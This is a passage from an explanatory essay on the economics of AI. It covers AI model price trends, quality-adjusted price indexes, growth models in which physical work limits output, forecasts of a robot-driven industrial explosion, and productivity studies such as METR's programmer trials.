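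Peak prices apply for seven hours each working day, or about a fifth of the week. A customer who used V4-Flash evenly around the clock would pay about 80 cents on average for output, nearly three times the old price. DeepSeek said it wanted to allocate its resources more reasonably, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Warns of 'Significant' Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* linked the rise to demand for computing outpacing supply. Economic theory predicts such a rise when servers are full.

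Google's increases, by contrast, came from the end of an introductory offer. It launched Gemini 4 Argon and its sister model Carbon at $2 for input and $10 for output, and both prices doubled on December 1, 2026. The prices of three of its cheaper Flash models are due to double on January 1, 2027. Anyone who measured Google's prices in November would have overstated their lasting decline.

List prices per token can also mislead because a token is not a fixed amount of work. Anthropic warned that Opus 4.7 and later models may split the same text into up to 35 percent more tokens, so with the price per token unchanged, a document could cost up to 35 percent more to process. Reasoning models also use more tokens than others, while a better model may need fewer attempts. Cost per finished task would be a better measure, but nobody outside the companies tracks it consistently.

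Customers often don't pay the standard price. Anthropic halves its prices for customers who can wait for results, and OpenAI charges double for faster answers and three times the standard rate for its fastest service. When OpenAI cut Luna's price, it left subscription prices unchanged but counted Luna use less against subscribers' limits, so subscribers got more for the same money.

### How official price indexes handle quality

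Government statisticians have faced the same problem with computers and phones for decades. The simplest method, a matched-model index, compares the price of the same product in two periods. Most closed AI models keep their launch price, and their successors often launch at that same price. In the example with two models, the old best model, with a score of 30, still cost $3 in the second year, so a matched-model index would show no change in its price.

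A second method, hedonic adjustment, estimates how much buyers pay for each feature and treats an improvement as a price cut. Demirer and colleagues found that, across models, each extra point of score goes with a price about 3.9 percent higher. The best model in the example gains 20 points and still costs $3. That improvement is worth:

e^(0.039 × 20) ≈ 2.2 times as much

The quality-adjusted price falls by about 54 percent. But score alone explains only a tenth of the differences in price. After the study accounted for open weights and other features, each point was associated with a 2.9 percent higher price, which would make the fall 44 percent. Tracking the cheapest model with a score of 30 gives a fall of 90 percent. The three methods give price declines of 0, about 50 and 90 percent over the same two years.

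Official price data has understated price declines before, for computer chips. The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel found that after Intel stopped cutting the prices of its older processors in the 2000s, the official matched-model index showed processor prices falling only slowly. Their hedonic index fell by more than 40 percent a year after 2008.

### Software, goods and services in the official figures

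The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the consumer price index, adjusts the prices of many products for changes in quality. The approximate price changes below cover 1998 to mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released.

| Category | Change in price |
|---|---|
| Televisions | Down more than 95% |
| Software and accessories | Down about 70% |
| Mobile phone service | Down about half |
| Clothing | Roughly unchanged |
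| All consumer prices | Up about 80% |
| Child care | More than doubled |
| College tuition | Nearly tripled |
| Hospital services | More than tripled |

Services that people provide in person became much more expensive, while software became cheaper. But the price of televisions, which factories have to build one at a time, fell further than the price of software, so digital delivery can't fully explain these changes. Manufacturers got much better at making screens, and many moved production to countries with lower wages. Statisticians also adjust prices for quality. They can measure a screen's size and resolution but have no simple unit for improvements in a spreadsheet program, so software prices may have fallen more than their price index shows.

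Quality adjustment can also move a price index when customers' bills have barely changed. In March 2017 the index for mobile phone service dropped 7 percent in one month, mainly because carriers had begun offering unlimited data again. Many customers were getting more data for about the same price.

Streaming prices, by contrast, have risen. Netflix's standard American plan cost $7.99 a month until 2014 and $17.99 from January 2025, an increase of 125 percent while general prices rose by about a third. Serving another viewer costs Netflix very little, but the company keeps paying for new programmes that viewers can't get elsewhere. Spotify kept its American subscription at $9.99 for twelve years, a cut of about a quarter after inflation, before raising it in 2023 and again in 2024. To adjust these prices for quality, statisticians would have to decide how much a larger or better catalogue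 is worth.

### The long record for computing

The economist William Nordhaus compiled the longest price record for anything resembling AI. In a 2007 study, he compared the cost of standard computations done by hand, by mechanical calculator and by electronic computer. Performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the measure. There was little progress until around the Second World War and very fast progress afterwards. The lower figure amounts to about 41 doublings. If nearly all of them came after 1945, performance doubled about every year and a half.

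Nordhaus measured what computers could do, whereas statistical agencies usually adjust for the features of each machine. He found that prices fell much faster than the official figures showed.

AI prices halved every ten weeks, falling several times as fast as computing costs did. They may not keep falling that fast. The AI price data cover only a few years at the start of a new industry, while the computing trend lasted six decades.

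The history of computer prices also resembles the flat average price on OpenRouter. A laptop today still costs hundreds of dollars, even though each calculation costs a tiny fraction of what it did on the first IBM PC. Buyers used most of the savings to get faster machines, and computer makers stayed in business.

### Prices of work that AI can now do

AI is now far cheaper than people for some tasks. OpenAI charges 3.4 cents a minute for live translation of speech, or about $2 an hour. Translating a 1,000-word document would take perhaps 1,500 tokens each way, which would cost about a tenth of a cent at GPT-6 Luna's prices. A human translator would charge $100 at 10 cents a word. That gap suggests the prices people charge should fall, but there is little evidence on whether they have, and much of it measures employment or earnings instead of prices.

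The economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American regions that used Google Translate more and less heavily. They estimated that the United States would have had about 28,000 more translator jobs by 2023 without machine translation. Yet the median pay of employed interpreters and translators rose from about $57,000 in May 2023 to $59,000 a year later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The pay figures exclude the self-employed, who do much of the work and may be easier to replace. In a 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, 43 percent of translators said generative AI had reduced the value of their income. The respondents were members who chose to answer, so the share may not apply to translators generally.

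Translators, like AI companies, can change what a unit of work involves. Suppose a translator who used to produce 300 words an hour at 10 cents each now corrects machine drafts at 700 words an hour for 5 cents each. The price per word has halved, but hourly pay has risen from $30 to $35, so a price index for words would show a fall while a wage survey would show a rise.

Freelance platforms offer better evidence because they record jobs and payments. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied Upwork, where companies hire freelancers. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most affected occupations, such as writing and editing, got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less than those in other occupations. That implies they earned about 3 percent less per job. This is a small fall, but the study covers only the first months after the release, when models were much weaker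 than today's.

On another large platform, Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that job posts for work prone to automation, such as writing and coding, fell 21 percent relative to posts for manual work within eight months. The remaining jobs were slightly more complex and offered slightly higher pay. If AI took the simplest and cheapest jobs, the average price would rise even if no client paid more for the same work, which is the reverse of the flat-average problem.

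The largest fall in stock image prices came before generative AI. Agencies often charged hundreds of dollars for a photograph until iStockphoto and similar sites began selling amateurs' pictures for about a dollar in the early 2000s. Google now charges between 3.4 and 24 cents for most generated images, depending on the model and resolution. Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam studied a marketplace that began to accept AI-generated images and found that the number of images on offer and sales rose, while many sellers who didn't use AI left. Their results are better evidence about competition than about the price of a comparable picture.

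Software subscriptions have mostly become more expensive. In January 2025 Microsoft raised the American price of its personal Microsoft 365 subscription from $6.99 to $9.99 a month when it added its AI assistant, Copilot. Later that year Adobe replaced its main Creative Cloud plan, which cost $59.99 a month, with a $69.99 plan that included more AI features. Subscribers who don't use the AI are paying more for the same programs. Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that the company had not clearly told customers they could keep a cheaper plan without Copilot.

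Many investors expect the opposite. They sold software shares heavily in early 2026, partly because they feared that companies would use AI to write their own programs or need fewer subscriptions. Falling share prices reflect lower expected profits, and subscription prices may never fall. Forecasts about AI's own prices have already gone wrong. Rai reports that in the summer of 2026 commentators spoke of a DeepSeek "death zone" in which its low prices would drive out more expensive models. Within weeks, DeepSeek had more than quadrupled its peak prices.

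## Growth models in which physical work limits output

If AI makes cognitive work much cheaper while physical work changes slowly, the effect on total output depends on how well one kind of work can replace the other. Economists have studied such imbalances since the 1960s.

### Baumol's cost disease

William Baumol, an American economist, noticed that the cost of live theatre and music kept rising faster than other prices. Four players take about as long to perform a Beethoven string quartet as they did two centuries ago, but their pay has to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere. Baumol published a general version of the argument in 1967, and economists now call the effect cost disease.

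Suppose a worker can make one chair an hour or give one haircut an hour, and both jobs pay $20 an hour. Over 35 years, better machines double the number of chairs a worker makes in an hour, while a haircut still takes an hour. If chairs still sell for $20 and materials cost nothing, chair makers now earn $40 an hour. Barbers have to earn about the same or they will leave to make chairs, so a haircut now costs about $40.

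If households keep buying one haircut for every chair, haircuts rise from half of their spending to two thirds, and two workers in three are barbers. Chair making still improves at 2 percent a year, but overall productivity growth falls from 1 percent to 0.67 percent because only a third of the work is now improving, down from half. Haircuts are no harder to afford, since an hour's wage still buys one. If households had bought far more chairs as chairs became cheaper, the share of spending on haircuts might not have risen.

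The large price rises for child care and hospitals, alongside falling prices for televisions, fit this pattern. In Baumol's day, machines mostly improved physical production, and the sectors with slow productivity growth included teaching, law and the arts. AI could change which sectors are slow, because productivity may start to rise quickly in work such as drafting contracts while still growing slowly in work such as roof repair.

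### A model with two inputs

A short formula shows how strongly a slow input can hold back a fast one. Let P be the amount of physical work in an economy and S the amount of cognitive work, whether people or machines do it. Output is:

Y = 1 / (0.5/P + 0.5/S)

The same formula gives the average speed of a journey that covers half the distance at speed P and half at speed S. Someone who walks the first half and flies the second still spends almost all the time walking.

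If P and S both start at 1, Y is 1. When AI raises S to 10, Y becomes 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or 1.82, so output rises by 82 percent. As S grows without limit, the second term approaches zero and Y approaches 2, so more cognitive work can at most double output while P stays at 1. If P then doubles, the limit on output doubles to 4.

In a competitive market, each input earns what one more unit of it adds to output:

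price of P = 0.5 × (Y/P)²

price of S = 0.5 × (Y/S)²

| | Start | S = 10 | S unlimited | S unlimited, P = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1.82 | 2 | 4 |
| Price of physical work | 0.50 | 1.65 | 2 | 2 |
| Price of cognitive work | 0.50 | 0.017 | 0 | 0 |
| Cognitive share of income | 50% | 9% | 0% | 0% |

When S rises tenfold, the price of cognitive work falls a hundredfold relative to that of physical work, and its share of income falls from 50 percent to 9 percent. The price of physical work more than triples, which is a strong reason to build machines that can do it.

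The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of their quantities when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Here a tenfold change in quantity goes with a hundredfold change in price, so the elasticity is 0.5. Economists call inputs complements when the elasticity is below one and substitutes when it is above one.

Spending on AI can grow while the share of income going to cognitive work shrinks, because S includes office work done by people. An AI company can take over work from accountants and translators and earn more every year, even as people and AI together earn less for all cognitive work.

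### When the inputs replace each other easily

For other elasticities, written σ, the formula becomes:

Y = (0.5 × P^r + 0.5 × S^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

This formula does not apply at σ = 1, where Y is the square root of P × S. P is 1 throughout the table.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output when S = 10 | Output when S = 1,000 | Cognitive share of income when S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 0.5% |
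| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 9% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 76% |

In these models, output has a ceiling only when the elasticity of substitution between physical work and work done by software is below one. A high elasticity would mean that people can get most of what they want from physical work in some other way, such as a video call instead of a flight, or a simulation instead of a crash test. But software can't replace a meal or a repaired pipe.

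Nobody has measured this elasticity directly. Most estimates are for capital and labour, and nearly all are below one. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a review of many studies that puts the figure at 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. It also reports that the share of American business income going to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computing power has grown enormously. When an input becomes much more plentiful but earns a smaller share of income, people are using it alongside other inputs rather than in place of them. But those computers did only what programmers had specified, and AI that can take over whole jobs might replace other inputs more easily.

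Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who wrote the paper with Christopher Tonetti, on the same history. Today's desktop computers are roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times more productive, and the American economy has kept growing at about 2 percent a year.

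### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's estimate

For small improvements, economists can skip the elasticity. In 1978 Charles Hulten proved that in an efficient, competitive economy, making one activity cheaper raises total factor productivity by:

gain = activity's share of total cost × proportional cost saving

If AI cuts the cost of tasks that make up 5 percent of the economy by 10 percent, productivity rises by 0.5 percent, which is the share multiplied by the cost saving. By the same rule, raising S by 10 percent in the two-input model, where its share is 50 percent, should raise output by about 5 percent. The exact increase is 4.8 percent. The rule fails for large changes because the shares change. If S rises tenfold and its share stays at 50 percent, output rises to 3.2 times its original level, compared with 1.8 times when the share shrinks as it does at an elasticity of 0.5.

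In 2024 Daron Acemoglu applied Hulten's theorem to AI by multiplying three estimates. He estimated that about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their importance in the economy, were exposed to AI, that about 23 percent of those would be worth automating within ten years, and that AI would cut total costs on the automated tasks by about 14.4 percent. The second figure came from the computer vision research behind the Brookings article on minimum viable scale. The third was based on a 27 percent saving in labour costs, which are only part of total costs.

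0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

AI would therefore raise total factor productivity by about 0.66 percent over a decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year with different inputs. By Jones and Tonetti's account, they got a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. The result is very sensitive to the inputs because they are multiplied together. If AI could affect half of all tasks, 80 percent of those were worth automating and the saving were 40 percent, the same calculation would give 16 percent over the decade.

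Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-making foundation Coefficient Giving, objects in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Acemoglu's estimate in effect assumed AI would stay at its 2023 level for ten years. That criticism has held up well. Binder points out that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Acemoglu's number is now best read as an estimate of what 2023 AI could do. His method remains useful for checking other claims, but with more capable AI the changes become too large for Hulten's rule, and forecasters need a model that includes an elasticity.

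### Kording and Marinescu on saturation

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), by the AI researcher Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu, uses a more detailed version of the two-input formula. It divides the economy into a physical sector and an "intelligence" sector, which covers everything people could do remotely. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they take. The key assumption is an elasticity of substitution of 0.6 between the two sectors, borrowed from estimates for capital and labour in American factories.

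With that elasticity, the value of extra intelligence shrinks towards zero while physical output stays fixed, an effect called intelligence saturation. This happens because intelligence can improve physical work but can't fully replace it. At an elasticity of 1.33, output can grow without limit.

Even when physical work limits output, the limit can be high. Kording and Marinescu's baseline numbers imply that if AI did all the intelligence work and became unlimited, output would be about 18 times what it was before any automation. Unlimited intelligence accounts for an eightfold rise, and the rest comes from office workers moving into physical jobs. But they chose the weight of the physical sector to illustrate how wages might move, so the 18-fold figure is not a forecast.

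In the baseline model, wages first rise, because cheap intelligence makes physical workers more productive, and then fall as office workers crowd into physical jobs. That result assumes fixed amounts of AI and physical machinery. If the amount of AI doubles every six months instead, wages rise and level off. Easier substitution between the sectors would raise output but lower wages during automation, because customers could do without the physical work that people had moved into.

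Their evidence for saturation is indirect. In one study they cite, cognitive ability falls slightly as earnings rise among the top 3 percent of earners. They also note that computers and communications equipment added at most one percentage point a year to growth, even in the 1990s and 2000s. The first finding concerns differences between people, so it may not apply to machines that can work in the millions. The second is also consistent with slow organisational change, as when firms took decades to reorganise around electric motors.

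### Jones and Tonetti on weak links

Jones and Tonetti divide work into many tasks and assume an elasticity of 0.3 between them. They call the tasks weak links, after a theory by the economist Michael Kremer, who named it for the rubber O-ring whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Thousands of parts worked, but one did not. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output grows by a factor of:

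(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Share automated without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (half of all labour income) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At the preferred elasticity of substitution (σ = 0.3), unlimited free software would therefore raise output by about 1 percent. Automating half of all labour, roughly the share people can do at a computer, would raise it by just under a fifth, equivalent to a good decade of growth. If σ were 0.75, automating the same half would more than triple output.

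They also model how automation feeds on itself, as richer economies do more research and the research automates more tasks. To estimate the speed of automation, they asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks in several industries and estimate when machines took over each one. They conclude that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If automation had stopped in 1950, American business would have lost at least 87 percent of its later growth in total factor productivity. These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the gap between the improvement rates of machines and people in the whole business sector shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

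They ran the model forward at two speeds.

| | Machines improve as they did across business | All machines improve as they did in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year in 2075 | 9.6% a year in 2040 |
| Longer run | Income 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must keep doing some tasks |

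Because no real economy reaches infinite income, the result means that growth keeps accelerating until some limit outside the model stops it. If people must always do some essential tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year.

These figures come from the paper's March 2026 version, which is labeled preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) quotes 13 percent growth by 2040 for the fast case, so the number has apparently changed between versions. The blog's own forecast is at least 30 percent, because its author expects automation to come sooner. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) explains that the gains in his model take so long to appear because growth accelerates strongly only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Computers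 can invert a matrix almost instantly, for example, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Many of the weak links in this model are cognitive. If AI agents also learn to choose the matrix, the remaining links will mostly be physical or personal. Jones and Tonetti's examples include rewiring a renovated building and caring for a patient with dementia overnight.

### Physical tasks that are harder to automate

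In a 2025 paper, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumed that AI can do any job given enough computing power, so no task permanently limits growth. In his model, machines eventually take over every task that growth depends on, wages settle at the cost of the computing that could replace a worker, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, are often hard for machines, while chess and algebra are easy for them. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, therefore changes one assumption in Restrepo's model, so that physical tasks need far more computing than cognitive ones and a few may be impossible to automate. If so, labour keeps a fixed share of income permanently.

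In Bara's worked example, a physical task needs ten million times as much computing as a cognitive one, and computing power grows by 22 percent a year. Machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92, and in between workers receive half of all income. These dates depend almost entirely on the growth rate. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power devoted to leading AI models doubles every six months, and at that pace the 92 years become 13. The example also has only half a million workers, and its figure for the world's yearly computing capacity is one that Bara elsewhere gives as capacity per second. The dates therefore can't be used as forecasts, although the logic of the model holds.

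Bara's choice of elasticity matters more than his dates. He sets it at one, so output has no ceiling even if machines never learn physical work. With half the weight on each kind of work and computing growing at his rate, output would grow by about 10 percent a year. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same economy would double its output and then stop growing.

In Epoch AI's *GATE* simulation, the amount of effective computing (hardware multiplied by software efficiency) determines what share of all labour tasks AI can do. More output pays for more computing, which automates more tasks and raises output further, so growth can accelerate. Users set how strongly tasks complement one another and can add an input in fixed supply, such as land. The model does not distinguish manual from cognitive tasks, a limitation Epoch AI acknowledges. It can therefore show how hard an investment boom might push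 against bottlenecks in general, but not what would happen if AI learned office work decades before plumbing.

Growiec and his colleagues treat physical capital and cognitive input as complements, as the two-input model does, and count computers and robots as physical capital. Once AI can do all cognitive work, this capital becomes the slowest-growing input, and its share of income rises towards 100 percent. But unlike the number of human workers, the stock of physical capital grows with investment, so a shortage of machines limits output only until people build more.

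### The case for rapid industrial growth

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, developed that point in a 2025 essay, *The Industrial Explosion*. They expect three stages, and think the first, in which AI tells human workers what to do and how, could multiply physical output by ten within a few years. Next, robots replace those workers, and factories run by AI build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this system could reproduce itself about once a year with current physical technology. In the third stage, much later, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

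A robot that works around the clock can pay for itself quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the price of the best humanoids at about $100,000 and estimates that a robot does about five times the yearly hours of a 40-hour-a-week employee, so it could earn back its price in six months. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker day and night. That robot pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks. If owners reinvest all the earnings, the number of robots doubles in the same time.

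Both calculations leave out most of what a robot needs to produce anything, including a factory, materials and electricity. Binder's main calculation includes these, using the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with the equipment and buildings each industry holds. He calculates how fast this economy could expand if robots replaced workers and all output went into expansion. He finds that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of the total.

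Today's economy grows so much more slowly partly because it consumes about four fifths of what it produces. Extra factories would be of little use without extra workers. The effect of reinvestment shows up in a simpler calculation, using Jones and Tonetti's assumptions that an economy needs $2.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output and that 5 percent of the capital wears out each year:

growth = share reinvested ÷ 2.5 − 0.05

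| Share of output reinvested | Growth a year, without any need for workers | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 23 |
| 50% | 15% | 5 |
| 100% | 35% | 2.3 |

Full automation would therefore not cause very fast growth in a country that still consumed 80 percent of its output, unless the machines also kept improving. Binder's economy doubles in 20 months when it reinvests half its output. It grows faster than the economy in the table, probably because it makes mostly machinery, materials and energy, and so needs fewer houses, shops and offices.

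He expects the first doubling of the whole economy's output to take several years, not one, from the day AI can do all human cognitive work. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, as investors competed for machine tools and construction workers.

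### Objections to the rapid case

Binder's argument starts from AI that can do any remote job, though he acknowledges that current systems are not close to this. He then assumes that such an AI could control robots. He reasons that the hardware must be good enough because people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s, including underwater construction and surgery. That is strong evidence for some jobs but weaker evidence for cheap robots working at human speed among people. Most humanoids sold so far have gone to research, training and shows. Kording and Marinescu add that robots get cheaper much more slowly than AI does. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 to about $20,000 over thirty years, and the decline is slowing.

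Factories also take time to build, and Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* concludes that robot output can't grow much faster than its current trend until new ones open. Most parts are not in short supply, but makers of high-precision reducers can currently support only about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly ten times the rate of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI expects this ceiling to rise as suppliers respond, so it delays growth for some years but does not limit it permanently. Even if annual production doubled every year from 50,000, a stock of a billion machines would take about 14 years to accumulate.

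Some tasks may stay with people. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone else could move to that task. In the table above, automating 95 percent of the economy without limit raises output only 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3, but that figure is for a case where the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, output would rise by another factor of 20, to about 72 times its starting level. Retraining everybody as an electrician or a nurse would take years, and some would be bad at it, so the true figure lies somewhere between 3.6 and 72.

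Binder deliberately measures physical output rather than gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything an economy produces. As goods became cheaper, Baumol's effect would raise the relative price of whatever people still did themselves, such as babysitting or singing. GDP could then grow much more slowly than the number of machines. This difference in measurement explains some of the gap between his forecast and Jones and Tonetti's.

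Governments could also refuse permission for the factories, mines and power lines, and residents could block them. Binder expects any such ban to push production to another state or country, which would grow rich from it. That may be right for robot factories, which a company can put almost anywhere, but it is less convincing for work that has to happen in a particular place, such as building homes in a city that restricts construction.

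### How fast physical capacity can grow

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes their disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. That explains some arguments, but the strongest case for rapid growth does not assume that inputs easily replace each other. Binder's basic calculation uses input-output tables, which fix the inputs needed for each product, so a tonne of aluminium always takes the same amount of electricity and ore. Its elasticity of substitution is therefore zero, which is stricter than Jones and Tonetti's 0.3.

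The two sides disagree mainly about the growth rate of P, the supply of physical work. In the two-input model with unlimited cognitive work, Y equals 2P, so output grows as fast as physical capacity. If P depends on people who get 0.5 percent better each year, output takes about 140 years to double. If P consists of machines that build machines, doubling might take one or two years. Neither growth rate was measured. Jones and Tonetti say they chose 0.5 percent partly by introspection, and Binder's annual doubling is for a hypothetical economy.

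The doubling time of robot production is the closest measure now available of how fast robots could build more robots. Epoch AI estimates that it averages about three years across all types of robot, and less for drones and wheeled machines. The number of industrial robots in use grew by 9 percent in 2025, a rate that would double it in eight years. Humanoid shipments have been quadrupling each year, but from such a small base that they have added almost nothing to physical capacity so far. People still do much of the work in the factories that make these machines, so current growth rates don't show how fast robots could multiply without human labor.

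## Experiments and statistics on productivity

Economists have measured AI's effect on output at scales from a single programming task to the whole American economy. They have mostly found large gains on single tasks, smaller gains in firms and hardly any so far in national statistics.

### Customer support and other early trials

The best-known study of AI at work covers about 5,200 customer support agents at a company that sells business software. Starting in late 2020, the company gave agents an AI assistant that read customers' messages and suggested replies. Agents got the assistant at different times, so the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet.

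Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. The least experienced resolved about a third more, while the best agents gained little speed and lost a little quality. The assistant had learned the most successful agents' methods from past chats, so it passed them on to novices. Agents seem to have retained some of what they learned, since those used to the assistant still did better during outages than those who had never had it, according to *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary published by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

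The 15 percent figure is now dated, because the assistant ran on a version of GPT-3, a model from 2020. The results of a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants are dated too. Consultants using GPT-4 worked about 25 percent faster on tasks that suited the model, but they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer on a task that the researchers had picked because the model handled it badly.

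Papers from 2026 often test old systems. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) analyses a trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, in which 302 workers supervised an AI agent as it answered customers and 345 others handled every chat themselves. The trial covered 680,676 chats over only 17 days in August 2024. Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the trial ended, so there is no comparison group for a longer period. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), also about Alibaba's customer service, gives evidence that AI can disrupt the routines of top-performing workers.

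### Programmers who were slower with AI

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran the trial that sceptics cite most. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI, mostly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7.

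The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20 percent. The slowdown is weak evidence about today's models. The misjudgment is more likely to last, and it matters because many estimates of AI's benefits come from asking people how much time they save.

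METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for the original group and by 4 percent for the new group. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI.

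Suppose, for example, that a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10 percent of the time on eight of them and 80 percent on the other two. The average saving is 24 percent, but if the programmer keeps the last two out of the trial, the measured saving is 10 percent. METR also cut pay from $150 an hour in the first trial to $50 in the second, which probably drove away more people. It concluded that AI was likely speeding up programmers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more.

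In a METR survey in spring 2026, respondents typically said that AI made them three times as fast and raised the value of their work 1.4 to 2 times. Value may have risen less than speed because people use AI for extra jobs they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. METR's own staff gave lower figures than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial (METR's survey report, 2026).

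The newest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave AI to every participant, which avoided the problem of finding people willing to work without it. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program for training an AI model, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. This small pilot used a single task, which suits AI well because anyone can check whether a program runs faster. It measured the gain from one model to the next, not the gain from AI as a whole, but it suggests that trials of a particular model quickly go out of date.

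### From written code to finished software

Company records cover far more programmers than trials do, and they also show whether the code ends up in a product. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data on 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. AI assistants, which suggest code as the programmer types, raised the amount of code by 5 to 12 percent, depending on the measure. AI agents, which carry out longer tasks largely by themselves, raised it by 20 to 30 percent.

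Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They found much larger gains, but these also shrank as work moved closer to a finished product.

| Sample | Gain in code written, with agents | Gain in finished software |
|---|---|---|
| 718 firms | 20% to 30% | Between zero and 12% |
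| 100,000 GitHub developers | 180% | 50% for projects, 30% for releases |

The first row counts completed tasks and features in the firms' planning software. Chen and Stratton estimate a small gain there, which they can't distinguish from zero. The gap between the rows probably comes partly from who counts as a user. The first row counts a firm once it has adopted the tool, even if many of its programmers don't use it, while the second row follows individuals who do. The 180 percent also refers to commits, or saved changes, which an agent may make more often than a person would.

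The breakdown of working time explains most of the shrinkage. Suppose a feature takes 100 hours: 40 to write the code, 20 for colleagues to review it and 40 for planning, meetings and testing. An agent that halves the writing time cuts the total to 80 hours, so output per hour rises by 25 percent. If the agent's code takes 50 percent longer to review, the total is 90 hours and the gain is 11 percent.

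Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer and drew more comments, and that a larger share of changes needed corrections. If the reviewers are senior engineers who were already busy, the extra code waits in a queue and the firm finishes no more than before. The title of *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company that told its engineers to double their output, describes the same bottleneck. Code review is an example, within a single firm, of the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's growth model. It is cognitive work, so AI that reviews code reliably would remove this bottleneck.

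Gains may also fade as the novelty wears off, as an earlier study of the Cursor editor in open-source projects found. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) tested this at Microsoft by comparing engineers who started using agents in the second week of January 2026 with colleagues who did not. The first group completed more code changes, and its lead persisted. But the engineers chose whether to start, and the keenest may have been about to do more work anyway.

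### Whole firms and labour markets

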